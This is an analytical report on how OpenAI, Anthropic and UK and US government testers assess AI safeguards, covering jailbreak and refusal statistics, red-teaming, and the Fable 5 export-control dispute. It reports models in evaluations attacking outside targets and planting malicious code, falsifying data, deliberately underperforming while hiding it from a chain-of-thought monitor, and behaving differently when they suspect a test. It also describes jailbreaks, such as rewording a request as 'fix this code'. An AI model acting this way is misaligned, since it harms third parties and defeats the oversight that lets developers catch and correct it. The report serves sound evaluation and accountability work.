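OpenAI gathered most of the evidence itself. The table lists its main safeguard results alongside those from outsiders, all as OpenAI reported them in the card.

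| Test | Who ran it | What they tested | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreak prompts | OpenAI | Model alone | 91.5% refused | 59.0% refused |
| Jailbreak prompts on severe biological risks | OpenAI | Model alone | 98.2% refused | 10.3% refused |
| Harmful biology requests | SecureBio | Model with safeguards | 82.9% refused | 66.2% refused |
| Malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads | Gray Swan | Model with safeguards | 8.5% success within 15 attempts | 27.0% success within 15 attempts |
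| New jailbreaks | Four private red-teaming organisations | Model with safeguards | None met OpenAI's severity criteria | No figure |

The 91.5% figure in OpenAI's September 1 announcement measures only the refusals trained into the model, with the production classifiers switched off, so the deployed system should do better. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI built the test from prompts designed to jailbreak its earlier models, and such a test will nearly always favour a newer model. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of the training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

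A refusal rate per prompt is also a poor measure of protection against a determined attacker, who can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would also have to get past the other safeguards and avoid a ban. OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which attackers adapt over a long conversation and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. It reports that Astra improved on earlier models on this test too.

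OpenAI's own red-teaming provides more evidence about the complete system. Its attackers had privileged access to the model's reasoning and to the internal rules that the safeguards enforce. Part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, counting only the computing for the model under attack. Old cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model tries to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into attacks. New searches found more jailbreaks that extracted help with exploits. OpenAI says it introduced mitigations for these jailbreaks, but does not report how many it found or how long each took to find. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues depends on those times.

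### What outsiders contributed

The four private organisations provide the card's only outside evidence on jailbreaks for hacking. Unlike ordinary users, they could see at which stage the safeguards had blocked an attempt, and several knew OpenAI's systems from earlier releases. They found no jailbreak that met the severity criteria. OpenAI set those criteria, which combine how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks with how far it weakens the model's abilities. The card does not name the organisations or give the hours they spent testing, and finding no such jailbreak is much stronger evidence after a thousand hours than after twenty. Long working relationships make testers more skilled but also give them a reason to want further contracts.

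In SecureBio's testing, the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. On OpenAI's own sets of biology prompts, the model alone gave safe answers 99.8% of the time for the most severe topics and 97.0% for topics with both peaceful and harmful uses. These results do not contradict each other, because the two organisations asked different questions and SecureBio has cautioned that answers other than refusals can vary greatly in how dangerous they are. But OpenAI's figures, read alone, make the safeguards look tighter than SecureBio's do.

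Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's experts saw one when they gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and no hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI's Critical rating was therefore more severe than Irregular's results alone would have supported. That counts in the company's favour, since a lower rating would have spared it delays and expense.

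UK AISI had tested the misuse safeguards of earlier OpenAI products such as ChatGPT Agent, but its work in the Astra card examined whether the model would misbehave on its own and whether its developers could notice. In simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The attacks included slipping malicious code into software that other people use. The institute cautioned that Astra often considered whether the setting was simulated, and said it did not know how much this affected the model's actions.

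Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had three days to test Astra. In a simulated research task, it found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest setting for reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned that this might be a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

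### A weaker monitor and a reason to accept it

OpenAI accepted one clear regression in Astra, which was harder to monitor than earlier models. Much of OpenAI's monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the working that it writes out before it answers. Astra's chain of thought revealed less of any misbehaviour, and Astra was far better at controlling what it wrote there. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on coding tasks on purpose and hide that it was doing so. The first layer of the company's production monitor detected this 2.1% of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

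OpenAI released the model anyway because Astra had respected restrictions much better than its predecessor in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The argument is that a less visible model is acceptable if it is also less inclined to misbehave. This argument is weakened by the fact that Astra also recognises tests more often, and may behave better when it does. To try to allow for this, OpenAI replayed about 54,000 real coding tasks with both models, and Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded cases in which either model had mentioned being tested. This helps, but it doesn't exclude cases in which a model recognised a test without saying so.

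OpenAI disclosed the problem prominently in its *Safety overview* (2026) on the day of the release. Six days later it revised the card to stress that the absence of observed failures did not show that the model was reliable. OpenAI deserves credit for both, but it added the caution only after the model was on sale.

### One sentence about the advisers

The card is dozens of pages long, and its account of the safeguards mentions the SAG in one sentence. OpenAI writes that an internal Safeguards Report informed the group's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

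The sentence most naturally means that the SAG recommended release and the leadership agreed, but it would also fit a recommendation with conditions, and OpenAI doesn't say whether there were any. OpenAI also doesn't give the group's reasoning, provide a record of the discussion or say whether any member objected. The card includes many arguments for the decision, so OpenAI can claim to have published its reasoning, as the framework requires, but readers can't tell from it whether the advisers had any effect. The card could have read the same if the SAG had asked for another month of red-teaming and the chief executive had refused.

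The full Safeguards Report contains details that might help attackers, so OpenAI has good reason to withhold them. But OpenAI could state in two lines what the SAG recommended, and whether the recommendation was unanimous, without revealing how to bypass the model's safeguards.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the preparedness team

Later in September, after alignment tests, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

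That refusal should raise a reader's confidence in OpenAI's approvals, though how much is less clear. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its own conduct, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to sell an agent that deceives its customers. Weak protection against misuse mostly endangers third parties, so a company has less incentive to hold a model back for that reason. The closest OpenAI has come to refusing a release on those grounds was when it delayed GPT-6 Astra, partly to strengthen its protections against hacking. It released the model within four weeks.

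In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and has agreed to let outside assessors work within the company.

The quality of such reviews depends on the staff who prepare the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites an August report in the Financial Times that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed. The two accounts may describe the same reorganisation, since a team's staff and its name can change separately. To assess the Astra review, one would need to know how many specialists worked on the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports in August and whom they answered to. The card's section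 on safeguards does not identify who wrote the internal report. If the specialists had dispersed only weeks before the company's first Critical rating, the SAG would have had less expert help at a time when it especially needed it. If the team was intact, OpenAI could settle the matter by describing the team's role.

### What California and the European Union require

OpenAI must now put some of this in writing under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which spells out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company intends to comply with both.

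The California act requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The act allows penalties for a developer that breaks its own framework, which gives the company's promises some legal force.

The European code puts more weight on disclosure to the regulator. A developer gives the EU's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model, but the public may get only a summary. In its framework, OpenAI says it draws on the SAG's recommendations to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. It says it will update the report if something materially undermines the justification, such as a serious incident,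 and will consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

These legal rules cover any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a lower threshold than that of the Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars.

Neither set of rules, as OpenAI describes them, requires a regulator to approve the safeguards before release or requires the company to publish what its advisers said. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the California act. It describes the Preparedness Framework as a statement of its own approach that in places goes beyond the law. The rules about the SAG are in the Preparedness Framework, and the Frontier Governance Framework only refers readers there for more detail. OpenAI might therefore break no law if it ignored its own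 advisers, though a court could interpret that reference differently.

### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, has complained that OpenAI did not publish risk assessments it had promised. The complaint concerns loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Because it does not concern misuse, it has no direct bearing on whether Astra's safeguards against hackers were good enough, but it is relevant to how far outsiders can make OpenAI keep its promises about disclosure.

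OpenAI's commitments on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, leave the company considerable discretion. The Preparedness Framework calls for a separate safeguards report on misalignment when a model reaches High or Critical in any category, but OpenAI promises to publish only information about the safeguards, which it may redact or summarise. The Frontier Governance Framework divides loss of control into three tiers of severity but describes them as exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. A watchdog can show that a document is missing from OpenAI's website, but only someone with access to the internal reports could tell whether the company did the assessment and kept it private or never did it.

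## What UK and US government testers found in company safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI gathered most of the evidence for their own verdicts on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra. Governments have run some of the most thorough outside tests. During 2025, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, attacked both companies' safeguards with permission and with far more inside knowledge than an ordinary misuser would have.

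Most of what the public knows about this work comes from the companies. Both companies published accounts on September 12, 2025. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to those posts instead of listing the institute's own findings. Neither company said how many hours the government testers had worked.

| Safeguards under attack | Testers | Serious weaknesses | Repairs | Who decided on release |
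|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, against biological misuse | UK AISI (from May 2025) and CAISI | Seven universal attacks | OpenAI patched all seven before release | OpenAI's leadership |
| ChatGPT Agent, against hijacking by outsiders | CAISI (July 2025) | Two security flaws | OpenAI fixed both within one business day, after release | OpenAI's leadership |
| GPT-5, against biological misuse | UK AISI (until August 2025) | Several jailbreaks, one of which got past every layer | OpenAI was still patching that one when it published the system card | OpenAI's leadership, after the SAG found the safeguards sufficient |
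| Anthropic's classifiers, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | UK AISI and CAISI (over about a year) | Several universal jailbreaks, total unpublished | Anthropic fixed some and was still working on at least one in September | Anthropic's chief executive and RSO |

### Inside OpenAI's defences

ChatGPT Agent browses the web and operates a computer for a user. It was the first product that OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology, which it did as a precaution. OpenAI guarded it with refusal training and two-stage monitoring, in which a reasoning model makes the final check. OpenAI later used the same kind of monitoring for GPT-6 Astra.

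UK AISI tried to find universal jailbreaks that would defeat OpenAI's safeguards as a whole. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. Its testers could read the monitor's chain of thought to see why an attack had failed. OpenAI also switched off some protections during testing, including the system that bans accounts.

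By switching off one layer at a time, a tester can see how much protection remains. If an attack fails while every layer is running, the tester may not know which layer stopped it or whether the others would have caught it too.

The testers worked in rounds, reporting attacks and then trying again after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. They began with an older model, o3, and an earlier set of protections. Over four rounds they found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company patched all seven and would share the updated system for further testing. That testing had not yet happened when OpenAI released the product in July, so the company relied on its own judgment that the final patches worked.

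By the time GPT-5 came out in August, UK AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned the monitors, and OpenAI used the institute's universal jailbreaks to improve the monitors and measure the improvement. Others concerned how OpenAI had assembled the product, which meant harmful inputs and outputs could pass undetected by the moderation system. Testing the classifier alone would have missed these problems. Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the classifiers were not running, had a similar weakness.

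### The jailbreak that was still open

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports that UK AISI found several jailbreaks that got past the model's trained refusals without making its answers worse. OpenAI's monitor caught the resulting outputs for all but one. That jailbreak evaded every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI says it "is being patched".

The same card says the SAG had found the safeguards sufficient, so a government tester's universal jailbreak did not prevent a favourable verdict even while it was still open. OpenAI argued that anyone developing the jailbreak would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost their account. UK AISI partly agreed. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the complete system had become substantially stronger, and by the end its own testers needed sophisticated techniques and set off many flags while developing an attack.

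OpenAI had some evidence that flags lead to bans. During the red-teaming of ChatGPT Agent, the company sent two days of the red-teamers' traffic through its normal enforcement process. The process queued every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned them all. OpenAI did not report how much the red-teamers could have extracted before the bans took effect.

The argument is strongest for an attacker who develops a jailbreak from scratch on a single account, because the trial and error sets off flags. An attacker who copies a finished jailbreak skips that step, so OpenAI depended on finding and fixing published jailbreaks quickly, much as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

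Other outside testers did not find what UK AISI found. FAR.AI spent 80 hours over a week attacking GPT-5. It found partial vulnerabilities and one possible way around the monitoring, which badly degraded the model's answers, but no full jailbreak that preserved their quality. OpenAI also hired 19 people with doctorates in biological fields, who worked for about 380 hours and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. Only three contained information OpenAI considered practically useful for developing a weapon, and OpenAI said the monitor would have blocked all three.

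UK AISI probably did better because it had more time and could read the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI points out that deep access can make a system look weaker than it would to an ordinary attacker. But the flaw was real, and a company would rather learn about it from a government tester than from a post on a forum. The monitor also needed this scrutiny because GPT-5 relied on it heavily once the model's own refusals failed. The monitor caught about 84% of the material it was supposed to catch in a deliberately difficult set of examples, many of which had fooled an earlier version. When FAR.AI tested ChatGPT Agent, it had warned that relying on monitoring in this way made it a potential single point of failure.

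The GPT-5 card says that CAISI tested the safeguards as well, but its account of government red-teaming gives only UK AISI's results.

### An attack on the user

CAISI's best-documented finding concerned a different danger, that a criminal might try to take control of ChatGPT Agent and turn it against its user. The agent can log in to websites for that person. Early access to the product helped CAISI's team understand how OpenAI had built it, and the team then attacked the released version.

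The team found two new security flaws. At first it thought they were harmless because other protections blocked attackers from using them. It then combined them with an attack on the AI itself, which succeeded about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonated the user on sites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

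Specialists in only conventional security or only machine learning might have dismissed the flaws, since each half of the attack looked harmless on its own. But the episode provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT Agent would have helped its own user make a weapon, so anyone who reads that the American government "tested the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent" needs to know which safeguards. The testers also found the flaws too late to affect the release decision, though a one-day repair limited the harm.

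### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic gave the UK and US governments several early versions of the classifiers that guard Claude against requests about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that testers could work with configurations ranging from no protection to full protection. They could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They also saw the classifiers' scores for each attempt, details of the safeguards' design, lists of known vulnerabilities and the content policy.

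The testers also received Anthropic's safeguards reports, while the public got only an edited version of the Opus 4 report. Anthropic says the testers questioned its assumptions about monitoring and rapid response and pointed out where its case needed more evidence. This is closer to reviewing a company's judgment that its safeguards are sufficient than anything OpenAI describes, but Anthropic doesn't say which assumptions the testers challenged or whether it changed its conclusions.

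Anthropic gives five examples of what the testers found, three of which involve universal jailbreaks. Some attacks disguised harmful requests, while others misled the classifiers about the context. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually. In one case, it concluded that a patch would not be enough because the jailbreak exploited a weakness in the design, so it restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

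The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Almost four months after Opus 4 went on sale, Anthropic described this work as recent and said it was using the result to improve its safeguards.

Anthropic's account is much vaguer about timing than OpenAI's. Anthropic says the testers found vulnerabilities "both before and after deployment", but mostly doesn't say when each was found. Readers therefore can't tell how many known vulnerabilities were unfixed when Anthropic decided that its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. UK AISI has given only a combined figure for the two companies. Its director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities" (Beaumont, 2025).

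### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI published its broadest findings in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after studying more than 30 frontier systems over two years. It reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information, with roughly the same accuracy as a similar model without safeguards.

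Some safeguards had nevertheless become much harder to break. UK AISI attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the older one in ten minutes using an already public vulnerability, while the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. UK AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

The forty-fold difference partly reflects whether a public attack happened to work. If someone had posted a suitable attack on the newer system beforehand, the test might have taken ten minutes again. Xander Davies of UK AISI called the time needed for an attack a "pretty rough metric" when he presented the comparison. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) also said that his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders made progress. If the testers were more skilled by the second test, the seven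 hours understate how much the safeguards had improved. But the public's protection depends on how the safeguards compare with current attackers, who are also improving.

The progress was also uneven. Davies described one model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others' took about five hours. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

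More capable models were not much more resistant to attack. Using data from a public competition, the institute found that models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance. It attributed most of the difference in safeguards to how much effort companies put into building and testing them. This is encouraging because companies can choose to make that effort, but it also means that a newer model is not necessarily better protected.

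The institute did not name the systems because, it wrote, it aimed to show general trends and not to compare models or developers. Readers learned that at least one recent frontier system had weak safeguards. The companies had presumably heard about their own results, but customers, legislators and anyone deciding whether to believe a particular verdict that safeguards were sufficient could not tell which system it was.

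In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automated attacks make the number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak a less useful measure of safety, because a program can keep trying overnight and many people can run it at once. Most of the red team's later posts that year covered how models behave of their own accord and whether monitors notice, rather than how people misuse them.

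### What a hundred hours without a jailbreak would show

Suppose a government team does attack a system for 100 expert hours and finds no universal jailbreak. How reassuring is that?

Assume that jailbreaks turn up at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in 100 hours is then e^(−100λ). A high rate would make such a blank result unlikely. The highest rate that would still produce one 5% of the time is given by

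e^(−100λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / 100 ≈ 0.03

The 95% upper bound is about 0.03 jailbreaks found per hour, so the mean time to find one is at least 1/0.03, or about 33 hours.

A hundred hours without a jailbreak is much weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true rate were at the upper bound, another 100 hours would have a 95% chance of producing one. At that rate, a thousand equally skilled people working four hours each would find 120 on average. To show with the same confidence that the mean time to find a jailbreak is at least 1,000 hours, a team would need to work about 3,000 hours without finding one.

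The bound also depends on three assumptions.

The rate must be constant, but testers spend their early hours learning how a system works, so the hundredth hour may be more productive than the first. If a jailbreak takes 150 hours of groundwork, a 100-hour test will never find it, however often it is repeated.

These bounds hold only if attackers are no better than the testers, and the GPT-5 results show how much this matters. FAR.AI's 80 hours without a full jailbreak would give a mean time to a jailbreak of at least 27 hours, and the 380 hours worked by OpenAI's biologists would give at least 127. UK AISI did break the system both groups were attacking. The results are consistent because each bound applies only to people with the same skills and access as the testers. The bounds also depend on how success is defined. If FAR.AI had counted its one degraded attack as a jailbreak, it would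 have had a find to report.

The hours recorded in a test also no longer describe the system people are using if the company has since changed its safeguards. Patching a hole may have made the system stronger, but adding a feature or retuning a classifier to reduce false alarms may have made it weaker.

By the same mathematics, if the two systems in the Trends Report's comparison had been equally hard to break, the second would have taken at least 42 times as long as the first in only about one trial in 43. The improvement is therefore probably real. Its size is much less certain, because a single jailbreak found after seven hours is compatible with a mean time anywhere from about 2 hours to more than 270.

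This calculation shows the limits of a short test for a company with a release date. A small team can find in a week that safeguards are bad, but it would take months of failed attacks by people at least as skilled as the likely misusers to provide much evidence that they are good.

### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Governments also run many tests that do not measure safeguards. On December 1, 2026, UK AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network and the hardest exercise of its kind that AISI had built. The network had been through a security review, and AISI had not deliberately added any way to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all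 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

UK AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the tests reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI warns in the abstract that the results therefore do not show how the models perform with the safeguards on, as they are for the public.

The institute had good reason to do this, because a model that refuses to attack the network would score zero without showing whether it could have succeeded. Testers need to know what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards or stealing the model. UK AISI did the same when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outside targets during simulated exercises. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AISI turned off the classifiers because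 they are designed to block such activity and it wanted to see what the model would attempt without them.

These tests can be dangerous. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber evaluation with open internet access in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had disabled some of the safety filters for this evaluation too. It noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

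The Zero Energy test did not cover GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards, so neither its result nor the fact that the UK government tested the model before release shows whether those safeguards are good or poor. The result is indirectly relevant to whether they are sufficient, because the more an unprotected model can do, the more harm each successful jailbreak could cause, and the stronger the safeguards have to be. In the risk formula of Clymer and colleagues, a capability test can help to estimate the damage, D, while a safeguard test estimates the delay that an attacker faces.

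A test of safeguards is one in which the testers at some point attack the complete system, in the form the company means to release. They may also use models with the safeguards switched off. UK AISI did this in 2025 as part of its attack on the safeguards, and Anthropic says the unprotected models helped testers score how harmful an answer was. When a company mentions government testing without saying that the testers attacked the complete system, readers should probably assume it was a capability test.

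### Weaknesses without a verdict

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI publicly declared a company's safeguards sufficient or insufficient in any of these cases. Their stated purposes partly explain why. UK AISI says its work on safeguards aims to help governments understand the risks and to help developers improve their security. The British government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the findings help companies to make "risk-aware deployment decisions", which leaves the decisions with the companies. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes CAISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic as finding security problems and improving how people measure AI security.

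There is a strong practical case for stopping there. The companies give these testers access voluntarily. Anthropic gave them lists of its known vulnerabilities, and it might have been much slower to do so if they could fail its model. The companies can also decline testing. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI.

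A pass mark would also be hard to choose. Every system UK AISI had tested by December 2025 would have failed if one universal jailbreak meant failure. A looser standard would require somebody to decide how much risk is tolerable, and experts in jailbreaking have no special authority to do that. A company could also keep citing a pass long after its safeguards had changed.

Testers who help fix a system are also poorly placed to judge the result. UK AISI met OpenAI's staff about once a week and reported vulnerabilities that OpenAI then fixed. If it had then certified GPT-5, it would have been judging work it had contributed to.

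The objection is that government testers may be the best-informed outsiders, yet the public does not hear their view on the most important question, whether the safeguards are sufficient. They have seen the safeguards from the inside and have no sales to lose if a release is late. When UK AISI told OpenAI about a jailbreak that evaded every layer of GPT-5's defences, it may have thought the release should wait for the patch, or it may have been content with the release going ahead. Readers have only OpenAI's published account of the finding and its reasons for not being alarmed.

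Silence also lets a company take more credit than it deserves, because many people who hear that two governments tested a product will assume that both approved it. The developer has a good deal of influence over what else they hear about the tests. OpenAI says it summarizes outside tests in its system cards and supports assessors in publishing more detail after a review for confidentiality and accuracy.

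The institutes seem right not to issue a general pass or fail while their access depends on the companies' goodwill, but they could still tell the public much more. For each model, they could publish whether they attacked the complete system, how many expert hours they spent, how many universal jailbreaks they found, and how many of those still worked on the day of release. None of this would explain how to carry out an attack, though they would need to briefly delay publishing the number of jailbreaks still open so that the announcement didn't send people looking for them. Readers could then do the 100-hour calculation for a real product instead of relying on the developer's summary.

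## Claude Fable 5: the US government rejects a developer's verdict

In 2025 government testers reported weaknesses and left the companies to decide what to do about them, but in June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic's judgment that the safeguards of its new model, Claude Fable 5, were good enough for the general public. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take the model offline worldwide. It was back online on July 1.

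### An order about capabilities

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, a week before the launch. It gave several agencies 60 days to build secret tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model in progress counted as covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" received it, and choose those partners together with officials. A rejected draft from May had allowed the government up to 90 days of access, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), while some in the industry wanted 14.

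Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, helps to build the tests and set the threshold, and then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are over it. The order provides no appeal, and because the tests are secret, outsiders cannot check whether the director has applied them correctly.

These tests measure capability, and nothing in the order requires anyone to judge safeguards, which is a large gap in a case like Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to everyone, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. A capability test with the safeguards removed would give both the same score.

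The order also disclaims any power to require licensing or preclearance. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or the reviews were too short to find the risks. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic ten days after the order under export law, which is binding.

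### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, under a policy that leaves release decisions to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. By then, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the formula used above for a hundred-hour test puts the mean time to find one at about 670 hours or more, for people with the testers' skills. This is strong evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, but it has little bearing on narrow ones, which Anthropic expected people to find.

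The company had prepared for those in other ways. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch. It also gave its classifiers an unusually wide "safety margin", so they blocked many requests that were probably harmless.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, were also testing Fable 5 and found a way past some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) adds that at least five other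 companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, but does not name them.

On June 12, at about 1 p.m., officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an unnamed source at the company. At 5:21 p.m., a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. American export rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

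The government seems to have intended the letter to force the models offline. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), an unnamed US official recalls that Amodei called Lutnick back when he realised the letter would have this effect, and that Lutnick confirmed this was the goal. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed these powers for publicly accessible AI systems.

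### "Fix this code"

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the most detailed public description of Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty, wrote it after Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. The Amazon researchers gave Fable 5 open-source software with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when asked to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code". Through several manual steps, the researchers turned its answers into scripts that test whether a repair works.

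Kahn (2026) explains in *Fix this code* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where a program is weak. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test all day and a model that refused to help would be useless to them. She predicted that nobody could meaningfully remove the behaviour and that any attempt would only make the model less useful for defence.

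Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow". On June 12 it said it had seen a demonstration involving a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Its later account was a little more serious, because in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But when Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, all eight could produce the same demonstration. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also identify the flaws Fable 5 had found.

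This comparison is the best evidence in the dispute, since anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it. But Anthropic ran it, and it shows only that Amazon's examples were easy. Researchers demonstrating a gap in a safeguard often choose known flaws because they can check the answers. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic describes a test of the more important question, whether "fix this code" would also have made Fable 5 find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

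Anthropic chose Moussouris, although she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which she was criticising. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, but she wrote that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report. Their signatures therefore add little support to her reading of it, though they could still comment on general matters, such as security teams' existing use of many other models to look for flaws. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told Sy and Hudgins of PBS on June 16 that many experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted, so other outsiders may have read it soon after Moussouris did.

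### What officials said, and on whose word

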